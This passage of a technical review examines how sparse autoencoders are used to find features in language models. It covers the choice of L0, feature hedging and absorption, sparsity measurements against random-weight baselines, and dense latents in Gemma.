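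A larger experiment had 50 correlated features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for frequent features were affected most. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct. Some mixing is expected when the limit is too high, because an SAE that can use more latents than it needs for an input can reach the same error with many different dictionaries, as with the rotated tennis and cooking directions.

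Setting L0 too low also does more lasting damage than setting it too high. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training with an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the SAE still learned the correct features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents remained wrong. They suggest that an SAE with mixed latents is in a local minimum that is hard to leave, whereas no similar pressure holds it in the solutions it finds when L0 is too high.

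### Why plots of sparsity against reconstruction mislead

Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and they count an SAE with lower error at the same L0 as better. In the 50-feature experiment, however, this comparison would rank an SAE with exactly the true directions below the trained SAE at low L0. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the SAE with the true directions had 4.88. The true directions did worse at L0 values below 11 because an SAE that mixes features can fit more information into a few latents.

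The plots can't show which L0 is too low either. Gao and colleagues used SAEs for GPT-4 to fit a formula for the unexplained share of variance at any number of latents and any k. For 65,536 latents, it gives about 0.45 at k = 32, 0.36 at k = 128 and 0.30 at k = 512. The decline is smooth, with no bend to mark the number of features that GPT-4 uses. They also warn against relying too heavily on the plots. With infinitely many latents, an SAE could have one for every possible activation vector and reconstruct everything perfectly with k = 1, but we would learn nothing from its dictionary.

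### Searching for the right L0 in language models

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain a component of the same feature, their directions become more similar. For example, if two otherwise perpendicular latents of length 1 each contain 0.2 of a third feature, their cosine similarity is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 instead of zero. The proposed measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

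c_dec = average of |cos(Dᵢ, Dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j.

The method is to train SAEs with a range of L0 values and choose one where c_dec is low. In the 50-feature experiment, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. This remained roughly true when the features overlapped in 40 dimensions. JumpReLU SAEs gave a similar result, and they settled at an L0 near 11 under a wide range of penalties, without any search.

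Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. As a separate check, they ran more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a few latents can identify known properties of a text. In layer 5 of Gemma and layer 7 of Llama, c_dec rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best at an L0 just above that point. In layer 12 of Gemma, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs.

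Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared these values with the SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website where researchers share SAEs. Most of the SAEs with a recorded L0 had an L0 below 100, including SAEs for much larger models. If these L0s are too low, they affect steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a latent's direction to its activations. Steering with a mixed latent would add several features at once, possibly in combinations that never occur in text. Some features could be added in negative amounts, which may not correspond to any concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this contributes to the disappointing results of steering with SAEs.

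The evidence for an L0 near 200 is weaker than the evidence from toy models. In layer 5 of Gemma, c_dec is nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so it can rule out very low values but does little to identify the best one. Probing performance agrees only loosely with c_dec at high L0. Using c_dec to choose L0 also assumes that the true directions are nearly perpendicular. Prieto and colleagues found that a network trained on real word statistics gave related words similar directions. An SAE that recovered those directions correctly would have a higher c_dec than one that made them closer to perpendicular.

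A single L0 may also be right for some latents and wrong for others. In layer 12 of Gemma, most latents overlapped less with typical activation vectors at an L0 of 750 than at 200, which suggests less mixing. But a group of overlaps at 750 was unusually large, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take as a sign that this L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU can give each latent a different threshold, which may be why it performed much better than BatchTopK at high L0.

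### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Researchers have named three ways that latents fail to match features one to one. These failures have different causes, so changing L0 affects some more than others.

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several specific latents where a smaller one has a single general latent. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues (2023) found one latent for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, in an SAE with 512 latents. An SAE with 4,096 latents had three, one responding mainly to letters, one to digits and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Splitting depends mostly on the number of latents, but a low k can encourage it, because one specific latent can replace a general latent plus a correction. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinite SAE with k = 1 and a latent for every vector.

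In feature absorption, a general latent is inactive on inputs that activate a more specific one. For example, a latent for sport could be inactive on text that activates a latent for tennis. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes a latent for words beginning with S that is inactive on the word "short". A latent for "short" is active instead, and its direction includes the information that the word begins with S. Because this uses one latent instead of two, absorption depends on how strongly the sparsity rule rewards using fewer latents. A penalty rewards every reduction in the number of active latents, whereas TopK rewards using one fewer only when another latent can take its place and reduce the error on something else.

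An SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features into the latents it has, which is called feature hedging. In the tennis and cooking example, an SAE with one latent has an error of 0.6 if it represents only tennis, but about 0.29 if it uses the direction (0.79, 0.62), which mixes the two. Raising k doesn't help, since there is only one latent to activate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed the same effect in SAEs with 25 latents trained on their 50 features. The latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most frequent, but still contained parts of the other 25. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the mixing caused by a low L0 as another form of hedging, and correcting L0 removes only that form.

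### Remedies and their limits

Matryoshka SAEs, whose name comes from Russian nesting dolls, address absorption with nested dictionaries. For example, the first 2,000 latents, the first 8,000 and all 32,000 might each have to reconstruct the activation vector. The loss is the sum of their errors:

‖f(x) − f̂₁(x)‖² + ‖f(x) − f̂₂(x)‖² + ‖f(x) − f̂₃(x)‖².

Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for sport but none for tennis. If the sport latent were inactive on tennis texts, the smallest dictionary would reconstruct them badly, so the loss discourages absorption. But because the smallest dictionary is a narrow SAE, it is prone to hedging. Its sport latent may include parts of the features for tennis, football and anything else that tends to occur with sport.

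*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit hierarchy in which a child latent can be active only if its parent is. This prevents the usual form of absorption between them, where the parent is inactive while the child is active. In the paper's tests, Tree SAEs matched or outperformed other SAEs on absorption and splitting.

Cao and colleagues also found that unrelated latents often pass a common test for parent and child, which checks whether the parent is active whenever the child is. In one case, a latent for times such as "weekdays" and "morning" was weakly active on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", so it counted as the parent of a latent for those political words. They therefore require both latents' directions to point towards the child's concept. None of this determines L0, so they still had to set it.

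BatchTopK and JumpReLU can give a complicated token more latents than a comma, but the average still depends on a number that researchers choose. Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to set the number of latents from each activation vector instead. If the active features are perpendicular, the squared length of f(x) equals the sum of their squared values, so their SAE adds latents until that sum roughly equals the squared length. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, this seems to give a much higher L0 than researchers usually consider practical, and the method has an additional setting that may influence L0. The method also assumes that features are nearly perpendicular, as c_dec does.

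Another proposal, by Ayonrinde and colleagues (2024), is to choose the SAE that gives the shortest total description of the data. Each active latent takes some bits to identify and some more to record its value. Identifying 32 latents out of 32,768 takes about 360 bits, and identifying 200 takes about 1,750. A higher L0 is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the error enough. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the method can compare only SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction errors. For a fixed number of latents, changing L0 changes the error, so the method can't be used to choose L0.

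A short description doesn't guarantee separate features either. Suppose every text mentions one of ten colours and one of ten shapes. A dictionary with a latent for each colour and each shape uses two of its 20 latents per text, and identifying them takes 7.6 bits. A dictionary with a latent for each of the 100 combinations uses only one per text, which takes 6.6 bits. The combined dictionary gives shorter descriptions unless we also count the bits needed to store its 80 additional directions.

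### Whether L0 is a free choice

One can regard L0 as a choice of resolution with no single correct value, and different uses do seem to favour different settings. Gao and colleagues found that as k rose, individual latents became better at identifying known properties, up to a point, but harder to explain by simple word patterns. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) used an SAE with 128 latents to remove the influence of a text's content from estimates of cause and effect. A lower k generally gave more accurate estimates, but a higher k gave confidence intervals that were more likely to contain the true value. The paper concludes that users may need to choose k according to which of these matters more to them.

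The number of latents seems even more a matter of choice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, a latent for Einstein breaks down into latents for scientists, Germany and famous people. A dictionary with the Einstein latent and one with only the three broader latents could both be useful. The paper therefore suggests choosing an SAE's size to suit the task.

The comparison with maps fails for L0 in the toy experiments. A map at a smaller scale leaves out side streets but keeps the main roads where they are. An SAE with too low an L0 leaves out rare features and also changes the directions of the latents for common ones. In the tennis and cooking example, the merged latent is just a sum of the two topics, learned because only one latent could be active, and not a broader concept such as "leisure". Someone who used it to find texts about cooking would mostly get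 texts about both topics.

These two positions are compatible if resolution means the size of the dictionary. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, the best L0 was 11 for an SAE with 50 latents and about 7.6 for one with 25. Researchers could therefore choose how many features to look for, but the data would then largely determine L0. Likewise, the best L0 of about 200 for Gemma and Llama applies to SAEs with 32,768 latents and can't be read as the models' own k. A larger dictionary would probably have a higher best L0, because it would also include rarer features.

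## Measurements of sparsity inside language models

Researchers set an SAE's L0 directly or through a penalty, so it can't by itself show how many features a model uses on an input. Measuring that requires a quantity that the SAE's settings don't determine, and a comparison with vectors or networks that lack the structure being tested for.

### A direct test on small models

Deng and colleagues designed an early test of this kind. For a set of activation vectors, they looked for a dictionary D and non-negative values h that minimize the average of

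‖f(x) − Dh‖² + λ × (sum of the values in h).

This is the loss of an SAE with an L1 penalty, but instead of using an encoder, they computed h step by step, much as in matching pursuit, and stopped when no inner product exceeded λ/2. They then compared four measures of sparsity.

| Measure | Definition | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero entries | average number of non-zero values | counts tiny values in full |
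| Final loss | the minimum that the search reaches | depends on the scale of the activations |
| Average coefficient norm | sum of the values, divided by the largest | ignores reconstruction error |
| Normalized loss | final loss, divided by λ times the largest value | levels off when many features are active |

Values of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 have a coefficient norm of 2. The normalized loss is also 2 if the reconstruction is perfect, because only the penalty remains, and higher otherwise. Both measures are weighted counts. Ten features with a value of 1 count as 10, and so does one feature with a value of 1 together with 90 features with a value of 0.1. Both measures can therefore be low even when k, in the strict sense of the theorems, is large.

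To calibrate the measures, Deng and colleagues generated vectors of 256 numbers from 1,024 random feature directions. Active features had values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the correct reading was half the number of active features. The coefficient norm and the normalized loss were accurate up to a reading of about 20, which corresponds to 40 active features, and levelled off above that. The number of non-zero entries was too high throughout. The coefficient norm and the normalized loss also distinguished sparse data from three kinds of non-sparse data: Gaussian vectors, vectors with random directions and very uneven lengths, and vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1. The number of non-zero entries did not distinguish sparse data from the vectors of uneven length, and the final loss did not distinguish it from the Gaussian vectors.

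They first applied the normalized loss to token embeddings, the fixed vectors a model looks up for each token before it uses any context. They tested small versions of BERT (a model that learns by filling in missing words), three tiny models for children's stories, and GPT-2-type models. Every loss was far below that of Gaussian vectors and within the range where the measure had been accurate. Wider embeddings had more active features, but the number grew more slowly than the width. In GPT-2, the three strongest components of "season" stood for television and radio shows, the seasons of the year, and lengths of time.

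Like the atoms of Arora and colleagues, these components cover all of a word's uses rather than its meaning at one place in a text. Deng and colleagues tested activations in context only for four BERT models, using sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. All layers were sparser than the Gaussian reference. The embedding layer was the sparsest, the middle layers were less sparse, and the last layers became sparser again. They attribute this pattern to the model detecting more and more features from layer to layer, then keeping only those needed for its prediction.

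The pattern across layers might simply result from how λ was set. Deng and colleagues lacked the computing power to adapt λ to each layer, so they decomposed the activations with one value per model. But the normalized loss is independent of scale only if λ grows in proportion to the activations. If the activations are larger in the middle layers, a fixed λ penalizes them less there, so more small values remain.

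The Gaussian reference vectors vary equally in all directions, whereas a model's activation vectors usually vary much more in some directions than in others. This difference alone allows activations to be described with fewer directions. For example, if all the activation vectors lie in a 10-dimensional subspace of a 256-dimensional space, 10 directions are always enough to describe each one, however many features are active. A stricter reference would be Gaussian vectors that vary in each direction as much as the activations do.

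It is also unclear whether the calibration carries over to large models. The synthetic data had at most eight features per dimension, and Deng and colleagues warn that with many more, a sparse sum starts to look Gaussian and the measures may fail. A layer of width 4,096 with a million features would have about 244 per dimension. The test therefore supports the sparsity hypothesis for small models but doesn't show whether large ones have 50 active features or 500.

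### What an SAE's L0 can reveal

Most of the available numbers for larger models come from SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on networks with random weights. *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs to build a search engine. The table lists these three examples and two projects from earlier sections.

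| Researchers | Model and layer | Latents | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, layers 12 and 19 | 73,728 | 80, 115, 160, 225 and 320 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 131,072 | 80, 115, 160, 225 and 320 |
| Heap and colleagues | Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, many layers | 64 times the width | 32 |
| Clavié and colleagues | three text-retrieval models, last layer | 32,768 | 16 |
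| Peng and colleagues | two embedding models, whole texts | 512 to 131,072 | 32 to 128 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Gemma-2-2b, layer 12 | 32,768 | about 200 (their estimate of the best value) |

Only the last row is an estimate from data. The others are settings that depend little on the model. In the first row, for example, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with five different L0s on the same layers. Clavié and colleagues found that raising the number of active latents above 16 brought no real gain in search quality. That is a good reason to use 16 for a search engine, but it doesn't show that a token has 16 features.

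On toy data, an SAE's L0 can be far from the true number of active features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* trained SAEs on a small network with 32 possible features, each active on 5 per cent of inputs, so an average input had 1.6 active features. The SAEs' L0 ranged from 4 to about 15, depending on the setting. The SAE with the lowest error had an L0 of about 13 and found only 11 per cent of the 22 features that the network had stored well. An SAE with an L0 of 4 found all 22, but it still used more than twice as many latents per input as there were active features.

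An SAE can also have a latent that matches a feature's direction but doesn't activate when the feature is present. In the same paper, 2 of the 22 matching latents in a well-trained SAE were never active when their feature was present, compared with 17 in a badly trained one. One cause is the antipodal pairs described by Elhage and colleagues. The usual test for a match ignores the sign of a direction, so a single latent can match both features of a pair. But the feature that points the opposite way makes the latent's value negative, and the encoder sets negative values to zero. L0 therefore leaves out some active features.

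L0 is more informative when reported with the reconstruction error. If 160 active latents explain 85 per cent of the variance in a layer's activations, those activations have a short, moderately accurate description. How surprising this is depends on how well 160 latents would describe vectors without sparse features.

### Counting features across a whole dataset

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a count that takes account of how much a model uses each feature. They add up each latent's values over a large set of inputs and divide by the total for all latents. With sᵢ as the resulting share of latent i, the number of effective features is

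F = e^H, where H = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …).

H is the entropy of the shares. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one latent has a share of 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, F is about 1.2. Rare and weak latents add little to F, so no threshold is needed.

For one early feed-forward layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 latents were active at least once. Bereska and colleagues report 5,600 effective features there in their text (11 times the layer's width) but 10,000 in a figure (20 times). Feed-forward layers had the most effective features and attention layers the fewest.

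These figures measure the size of the dictionary in use, which is closer to M than to k. Suppose 1,000 latents each have a share of one thousandth. F is 1,000 whether every latent is weakly active on every token or each token strongly activates just one. F can therefore be the same for the densest and the sparsest possible use of a dictionary.

F can still provide indirect evidence about k, because superposition works well only if few features are active together. Bereska and colleagues tested this with small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. These tasks need mostly the same features on every input, so the features aren't sparse. When the researchers gave these networks fewer dimensions, F never clearly exceeded the number of dimensions. The networks had about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting, and with fewer dimensions than that, they lost features and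 eventually failed at the task. Pythia-70M, by contrast, had many more effective features than dimensions, as expected if features of language are sparse. But the comparison is loose because the SAEs for Pythia-70M came from other researchers.

The number of effective features, F, also depends on the SAE. In a task with a limited number of meaningful features, F levelled off as the dictionary grew if the L1 penalty was strong enough. With a penalty ten times weaker, F kept growing. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing values only between SAEs with the same settings.

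### The frequencies of latents

In any model, the activation frequencies of all latents add up to L0, the average number of latents active per token. In the SAEs of Clavié and colleagues, exactly 16 of 32,768 latents are active on each token, so the average frequency must be 1 in 2,048. This doesn't determine how evenly the frequencies are spread. Every latent could be active on 1 token in 2,048, or a few could be active often and most only rarely, as happens with words.

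Clavié and colleagues applied such an SAE to a large collection of web passages and found that the frequencies of its latents roughly followed a Zipf curve. The curve had a group of very common latents at the top and then fell less steeply than the curve for words. Some flattening at the top is unavoidable, because if the frequencies of 32,768 latents followed Zipf's law exactly and added up to 16, the most common latent would have to be active on 146 per cent of tokens.

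The shape was regular enough for Clavié and colleagues to treat latents as words in BM25, a standard search formula that gives rare words more weight. On a set of 15 search tasks, this worked slightly better than the usual method for one retrieval model (0.526 against 0.521 on a scale from 0 to 1) and much better for another (0.474 against 0.415). With a BERT model not trained for retrieval, it scored only 0.245, so the latents' usefulness for search comes from what the retrieval models have learned.

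The Zipf curve could come from the text. About a third of the latents responded to a particular word wherever it occurred, so they were active about as often as their words appeared. A model with random weights would produce the same frequencies if the current token could still be identified from its activations. The curve does suggest that the latents active on a token include a few very common ones and several much rarer ones, and the token's L0 counts both.

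### Sparse neurons

Researchers can measure the activity of individual neurons without a dictionary, so they don't have to choose an L0. Saphra and Lopez did this in 2019 for an LSTM (a kind of network common before transformers) with two layers of 200 units. They measured sparsity by dividing a vector's Euclidean length by the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The result is 1 if a single unit is active and 1/√n if n units are equally active, so it ranges from 0.07 to 1 for 200 units.

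Although nothing in the training rewarded sparse activity, the network's activations were concentrated in fewer units when the input word was more common in the training data. For words the network had to predict, the gradients, which are used to adjust the weights, showed this pattern. Saphra and Lopez suggest that specialized units may handle common words, or that a few units may record how frequent a word is. Their results are correlations with word frequency, so they don't show how many units are typically active.

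Features can be sparse even when neuron activations are not, and SAEs are meant for this situation. In the earlier example with tennis along (1, 0), a text about tennis activates one neuron. If the model instead used the direction (0.71, 0.71) for tennis, the same text would activate both neurons equally but would still have only one active feature.

Some inactivity among neurons can also arise without language or learning. In a layer with random weights centred on zero, no biases and a ReLU, each neuron's input is as likely to be negative as positive, so about half of the neurons output zero on any input, even pure noise.

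### Transformers with random weights

If sparse, interpretable latents show that a model has learned sparse features, they should be absent from a model that hasn't learned anything. Heap and colleagues tested this with Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomized the rest. They also used the models as they were before training. As a control, they used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with a new random vector every time the token occurred.

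Researchers trained an SAE with 32 active latents on each layer they studied. Another language model then described what activated a latent, and the researchers tested whether the description could be used to pick out correctly marked examples. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. The control scored close to chance. In reconstruction, the randomized models were also much closer to the trained one than to the control.

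A good reconstruction from 32 latents and a good description of each latent can both come from the text and the architecture alone, so neither proves that a model has learned sparse features. In the control, the scores fell sharply once tokens no longer had consistent vectors, which shows how much the results depend on the text.

A random network can pass on sparsity that is already in its input. If the input is f(x) = Az(x), multiplying by any matrix W gives

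Wf(x) = (WA)z(x).

The directions change, but the list z(x) and k stay the same. At the embedding layer of a language model, sparsity is trivial. Every token embedding in Pythia is one of about 50,000 fixed vectors, so a dictionary with one latent per token reconstructs it perfectly with k = 1. The SAEs for the largest Pythia model had about 262,000 latents, more than enough for every token to have its own.

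Random networks may also make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data built from sparse features, and separately Gaussian data, through a small random network with ReLUs. Before the data entered the network, SAEs could reconstruct the sparse data as accurately as the Gaussian data with far less activity. After the data passed through the network, the difference was small. The output of a random network can therefore look fairly sparse even if its input had no sparse features. Heap and colleagues do not determine which of the two effects matters more in a full transformer.

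They ran the same test on GloVe vectors, a standard set of word vectors, and found them sparser than Gaussian vectors with the same mean and variance, but the gap was smaller than for the artificial sparse data. This result is a reason to be cautious about the large gap that Deng and colleagues found for token embeddings, which they measured against a less demanding reference.

Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each latent, using the entropy of its activation over tokens. In the trained models, this entropy rose from layer to layer, so latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. In the randomized models, it stayed low, and most latents responded to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. The control had high entropy throughout, because a latent can't respond consistently to a token that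 keeps changing. High entropy therefore indicates learning only if the latents' descriptions are also good.

Other comparisons found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues found better descriptions for a trained one-layer transformer than for a random one, and Heap and colleagues saw a similar difference in their smallest models. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess networks, in which SAEs extracted much more structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language differs from chess because its rare concepts are already visible in its words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the reproducibility of latents across runs also distinguished trained from random weights in GPT-2.

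### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomized the SAE. They used three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only which inputs activate each latent, and how strongly.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point has to stay at 0.8 or above.
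- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine each latent's reading. Training adjusts the thresholds and the directions.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160, a normal JumpReLU SAE explained 85 per cent of the variance. The soft-frozen version explained 79 per cent, the one with a frozen encoder 60 per cent and the one with a frozen decoder 58 per cent.

The baselines did even better on tests of meaning. Automatic descriptions predicted a latent's activity with an accuracy of 0.90 for a normal BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for a soft-frozen one, where guessing gives 0.5. In a test of whether a single latent can identify a topic, a language or a sentiment, the normal SAE and the frozen decoder both scored 0.70 at an L0 of 225. The last test replaced some of the latent values for one word, such as "Paris", with those for another, such as "Tokyo", to change the country the model gave for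 the city but not the language. Normal SAEs scored between 0.72 and 0.74 at an L0 of 160 or more, frozen decoders between 0.57 and 0.62, and soft-frozen ones up to 0.78.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't confirm that an SAE has found the model's features. They argue that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. They present this as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs, and suggest that a new type of SAE should be required to clearly beat the baselines.

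In the soft-frozen baseline, each latent can move a long way from its random starting direction towards a real feature, though usually not as far as the similarity of 0.7 that Peng and colleagues required for a match. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction at right angles to the start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. If this baseline scores well, a rough approximation of the features is enough to pass the test. The frozen decoder is the better test of whether directions matter at all.

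The baselines' poor reconstruction is more relevant to sparsity than their success at the other tests. With the same number of latents and the same L0, learned directions leave 15 per cent of the variance unexplained and random ones leave 42 per cent. Olshausen and Field found a similar result when they compared learned and random patterns for images. The activations must have some structure that a learned dictionary can exploit, but it need not consist of sparse features, because learned directions can also concentrate where the activations vary most. Korznikov and colleagues also used random directions with the same covariance as the activations, which are a fairer comparison because they concentrate there too.

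### Good reconstruction without the right features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of SAE on synthetic data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, of which 20 were active on average. The SAEs matched the data, with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When all features were equally frequent, the TopK SAE found 99.9 per cent of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs found almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK has less room for alternative solutions because it strictly limits the number of active latents on every input.

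They then gave the features very different frequencies, from about 1 in 300,000 inputs to 1 in 16. All four SAE types explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK found only 43 per cent of the features and the others between 7 and 9 per cent. Nearly all the features found were frequent ones, as the recovery principle predicts. With these frequencies, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all activity, and the most common 43 per cent for nearly 99 per cent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct well, with the correct L0, while missing most of the features.

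This experiment is harder than the real case in that its features interfere more with one another. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the interference on a linear readout has a standard deviation of about 0.45. With 160 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, it would be about 0.26 if the directions were random. But the experiment is easier in that the synthetic features were independent, and Korznikov and colleagues expect correlations to make recovery more difficult.

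### Separating the model's sparsity from the tool's

If sparsity is a property of the model, it should persist when researchers change the tool they measure it with, and weaken when they replace the model or its activations with a suitable control. The most direct comparison would measure reconstruction error over a range of L0 for three sets of vectors: the activations of a trained model, the activations of the same model with random weights, and Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the trained activations. If the trained model's activations needed fewer latents than the Gaussian vectors for the same accuracy, they would have structure beyond their covariance. If they also needed fewer than the random model's activations, training would have added to the sparsity that comes from the tokens and the architecture. The results of Heap and colleagues at an L0 of 32 show little sign that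 training adds sparsity in this way. This doesn't make the trained model's features any less real, because training could replace features for single tokens with more abstract ones and leave the number of active features much the same.

A second kind of evidence would be a number of active features (L0) that stays roughly constant as the sparsity setting changes. The L0 of JumpReLU SAEs did this in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy experiments. If different types of SAE trained on a language model plateaued at the same L0, the result would be hard to explain as a product of the SAEs themselves. Researchers would also have to show that L0 levels off as the dictionary grows.

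The number of active latents should also vary with the text. TopK fixes this number, but a rule with fixed thresholds lets it vary. One could add unrelated subjects to a sentence one at a time and check whether the number of active latents at its end rises with the number of subjects the model still represents. A random network is a useful control here too, since longer sentences may change the activations even without learned concepts.

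The strongest evidence would come from the model's own behaviour. If a model relies on few features being active together, it should make more errors when a text forces many of them to be active at once, even if each is easy to read on its own. It should be most likely to report an absent concept as present when that concept's direction is similar to those of concepts in the text. An SAE would help to choose the concepts, but the errors would be measured from the model's answers, which don't depend on the SAE's L0 setting.

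## Features that are active on most text, and what sparse codes leave out

Dense latents, which are active on a large share of all tokens, could represent properties that the model tracks on nearly every token. In that case, part of the model's internal state isn't sparse. They could also be artefacts, meaning directions that lower the SAE's training loss but match nothing the model uses. Analysts should study dense latents in the first case and try to get rid of them in the second.

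### Removing the dense subspace

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. They mainly studied JumpReLU SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection, using those with 16,384 latents for each layer of Gemma-2-2B. They also trained TopK SAEs on Gemma and GPT-2. Their figures imply that the Gemma Scope SAE for the last layer, layer 25, has about 105 dense latents, or 0.6 per cent of the dictionary. Each adds more than 0.1 to L0, so together they add more than 10.

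To find out whether training alone produces dense latents, Sun and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents. They then removed the part of every activation vector that lay in this subspace and trained a new SAE on the rest. This SAE learned almost no dense latents, whether it had 16,384 latents or 32,768. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, many more dense latents formed. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents, which levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

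Dense latents therefore depend on something in the activations, but this need not be a set of dense features. If hundreds of rare features had directions crowded into a few dimensions, and most tokens activated at least one of them, an SAE could approximate them with a few dense latents. Removing the subspace would then remove the rare features too, and the new SAE would form no dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are mixtures of this kind.

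### Pairs of opposite directions

Most dense latents have a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues compared pairs of latents by multiplying the cosine similarity of their reading directions by that of their writing directions. A latent's score is its highest product with any other latent. A score near 1 means that the two latents are nearly opposite or nearly identical in both directions, and no near-identical pairs appeared. Most latents active on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9. Dense latents also tended to score highly in the TopK SAEs and in GPT-2.

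The pairs probably arise because latent values can't be negative. If a model stores a quantity t, positive on some tokens and negative on others, along a direction a, an SAE needs two latents to represent it:

ta = max(t, 0) × a + max(−t, 0) × (−a).

One of the two latents is active whenever t isn't zero. Together they represent a single quantity, unlike the antipodal pairs in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, where two rare features share one dimension.

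*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, confirms that the two latents in a pair are never active together. It also reports that SAEs trained with different seeds find the same dense subspace but different latents within it. The rotation problem would lead to this result, since the quantities these latents represent are active together on most tokens. Sun and colleagues warn that dense latents may span the right subspace without matching the model's own directions. Descriptions of individual dense latents are therefore less reliable than the finding that the subspace matters.

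### What dense latents do

Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents into six kinds, which together cover fewer than half of them. Position latents, one of two kinds common in early layers, follow the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole input. One latent in layer 5, for example, is active at the beginnings of sentences. Sun and colleagues found position latents by projecting activations from 5,000 texts onto each latent's direction and looking for a rank correlation above 0.4 with the distance. One paragraph latent didn't respond to line breaks inserted only for formatting, so it seems to follow real paragraphs. Tracking position all the time would be useful to a model, for instance for predicting when a sentence will end.

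Meaningful-word latents respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs rather than words such as "the" and "of". Whether a token belongs to one of these four parts of speech predicts whether such a latent is active, with an AUC of about 0.8, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The middle layers contain context-binding latents, whose meaning seems to change from text to text. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues had Gemma continue texts while they steered it towards one latent or the other, and a second language model judged which latent's passages the continuation resembled. For the most successful pairs, the judge found 2 to 5 per cent of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text, but 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues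 acknowledge that the latents could still stand for abstract properties that are hard to describe.

In the last layers, many dense latents affect the model's output. The unembedding matrix turns the final activation vector into a score for each possible next token, but some directions in that vector barely affect the scores. Nullspace latents read from these directions and make up 40 per cent of the dense latents in layer 25. Removing the direction of one pair lowered the entropy of Gemma's predictions, meaning the model became more certain. The effect was much smaller when Sun and colleagues held fixed the step that rescales the activation vector before the unembedding. This suggests that a large component in one of these directions makes the vector longer, so rescaling shrinks everything else and brings the token scores closer together. Some nullspace latents had hardly any effect on entropy,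 so they may do something else.

Alphabet latents promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One for R is active on 16 per cent of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Only 21 of the 114 alphabet latents in layer 25 are dense. The others include latents for longer beginnings, such as one for "br" that is active on 0.6 per cent of tokens.

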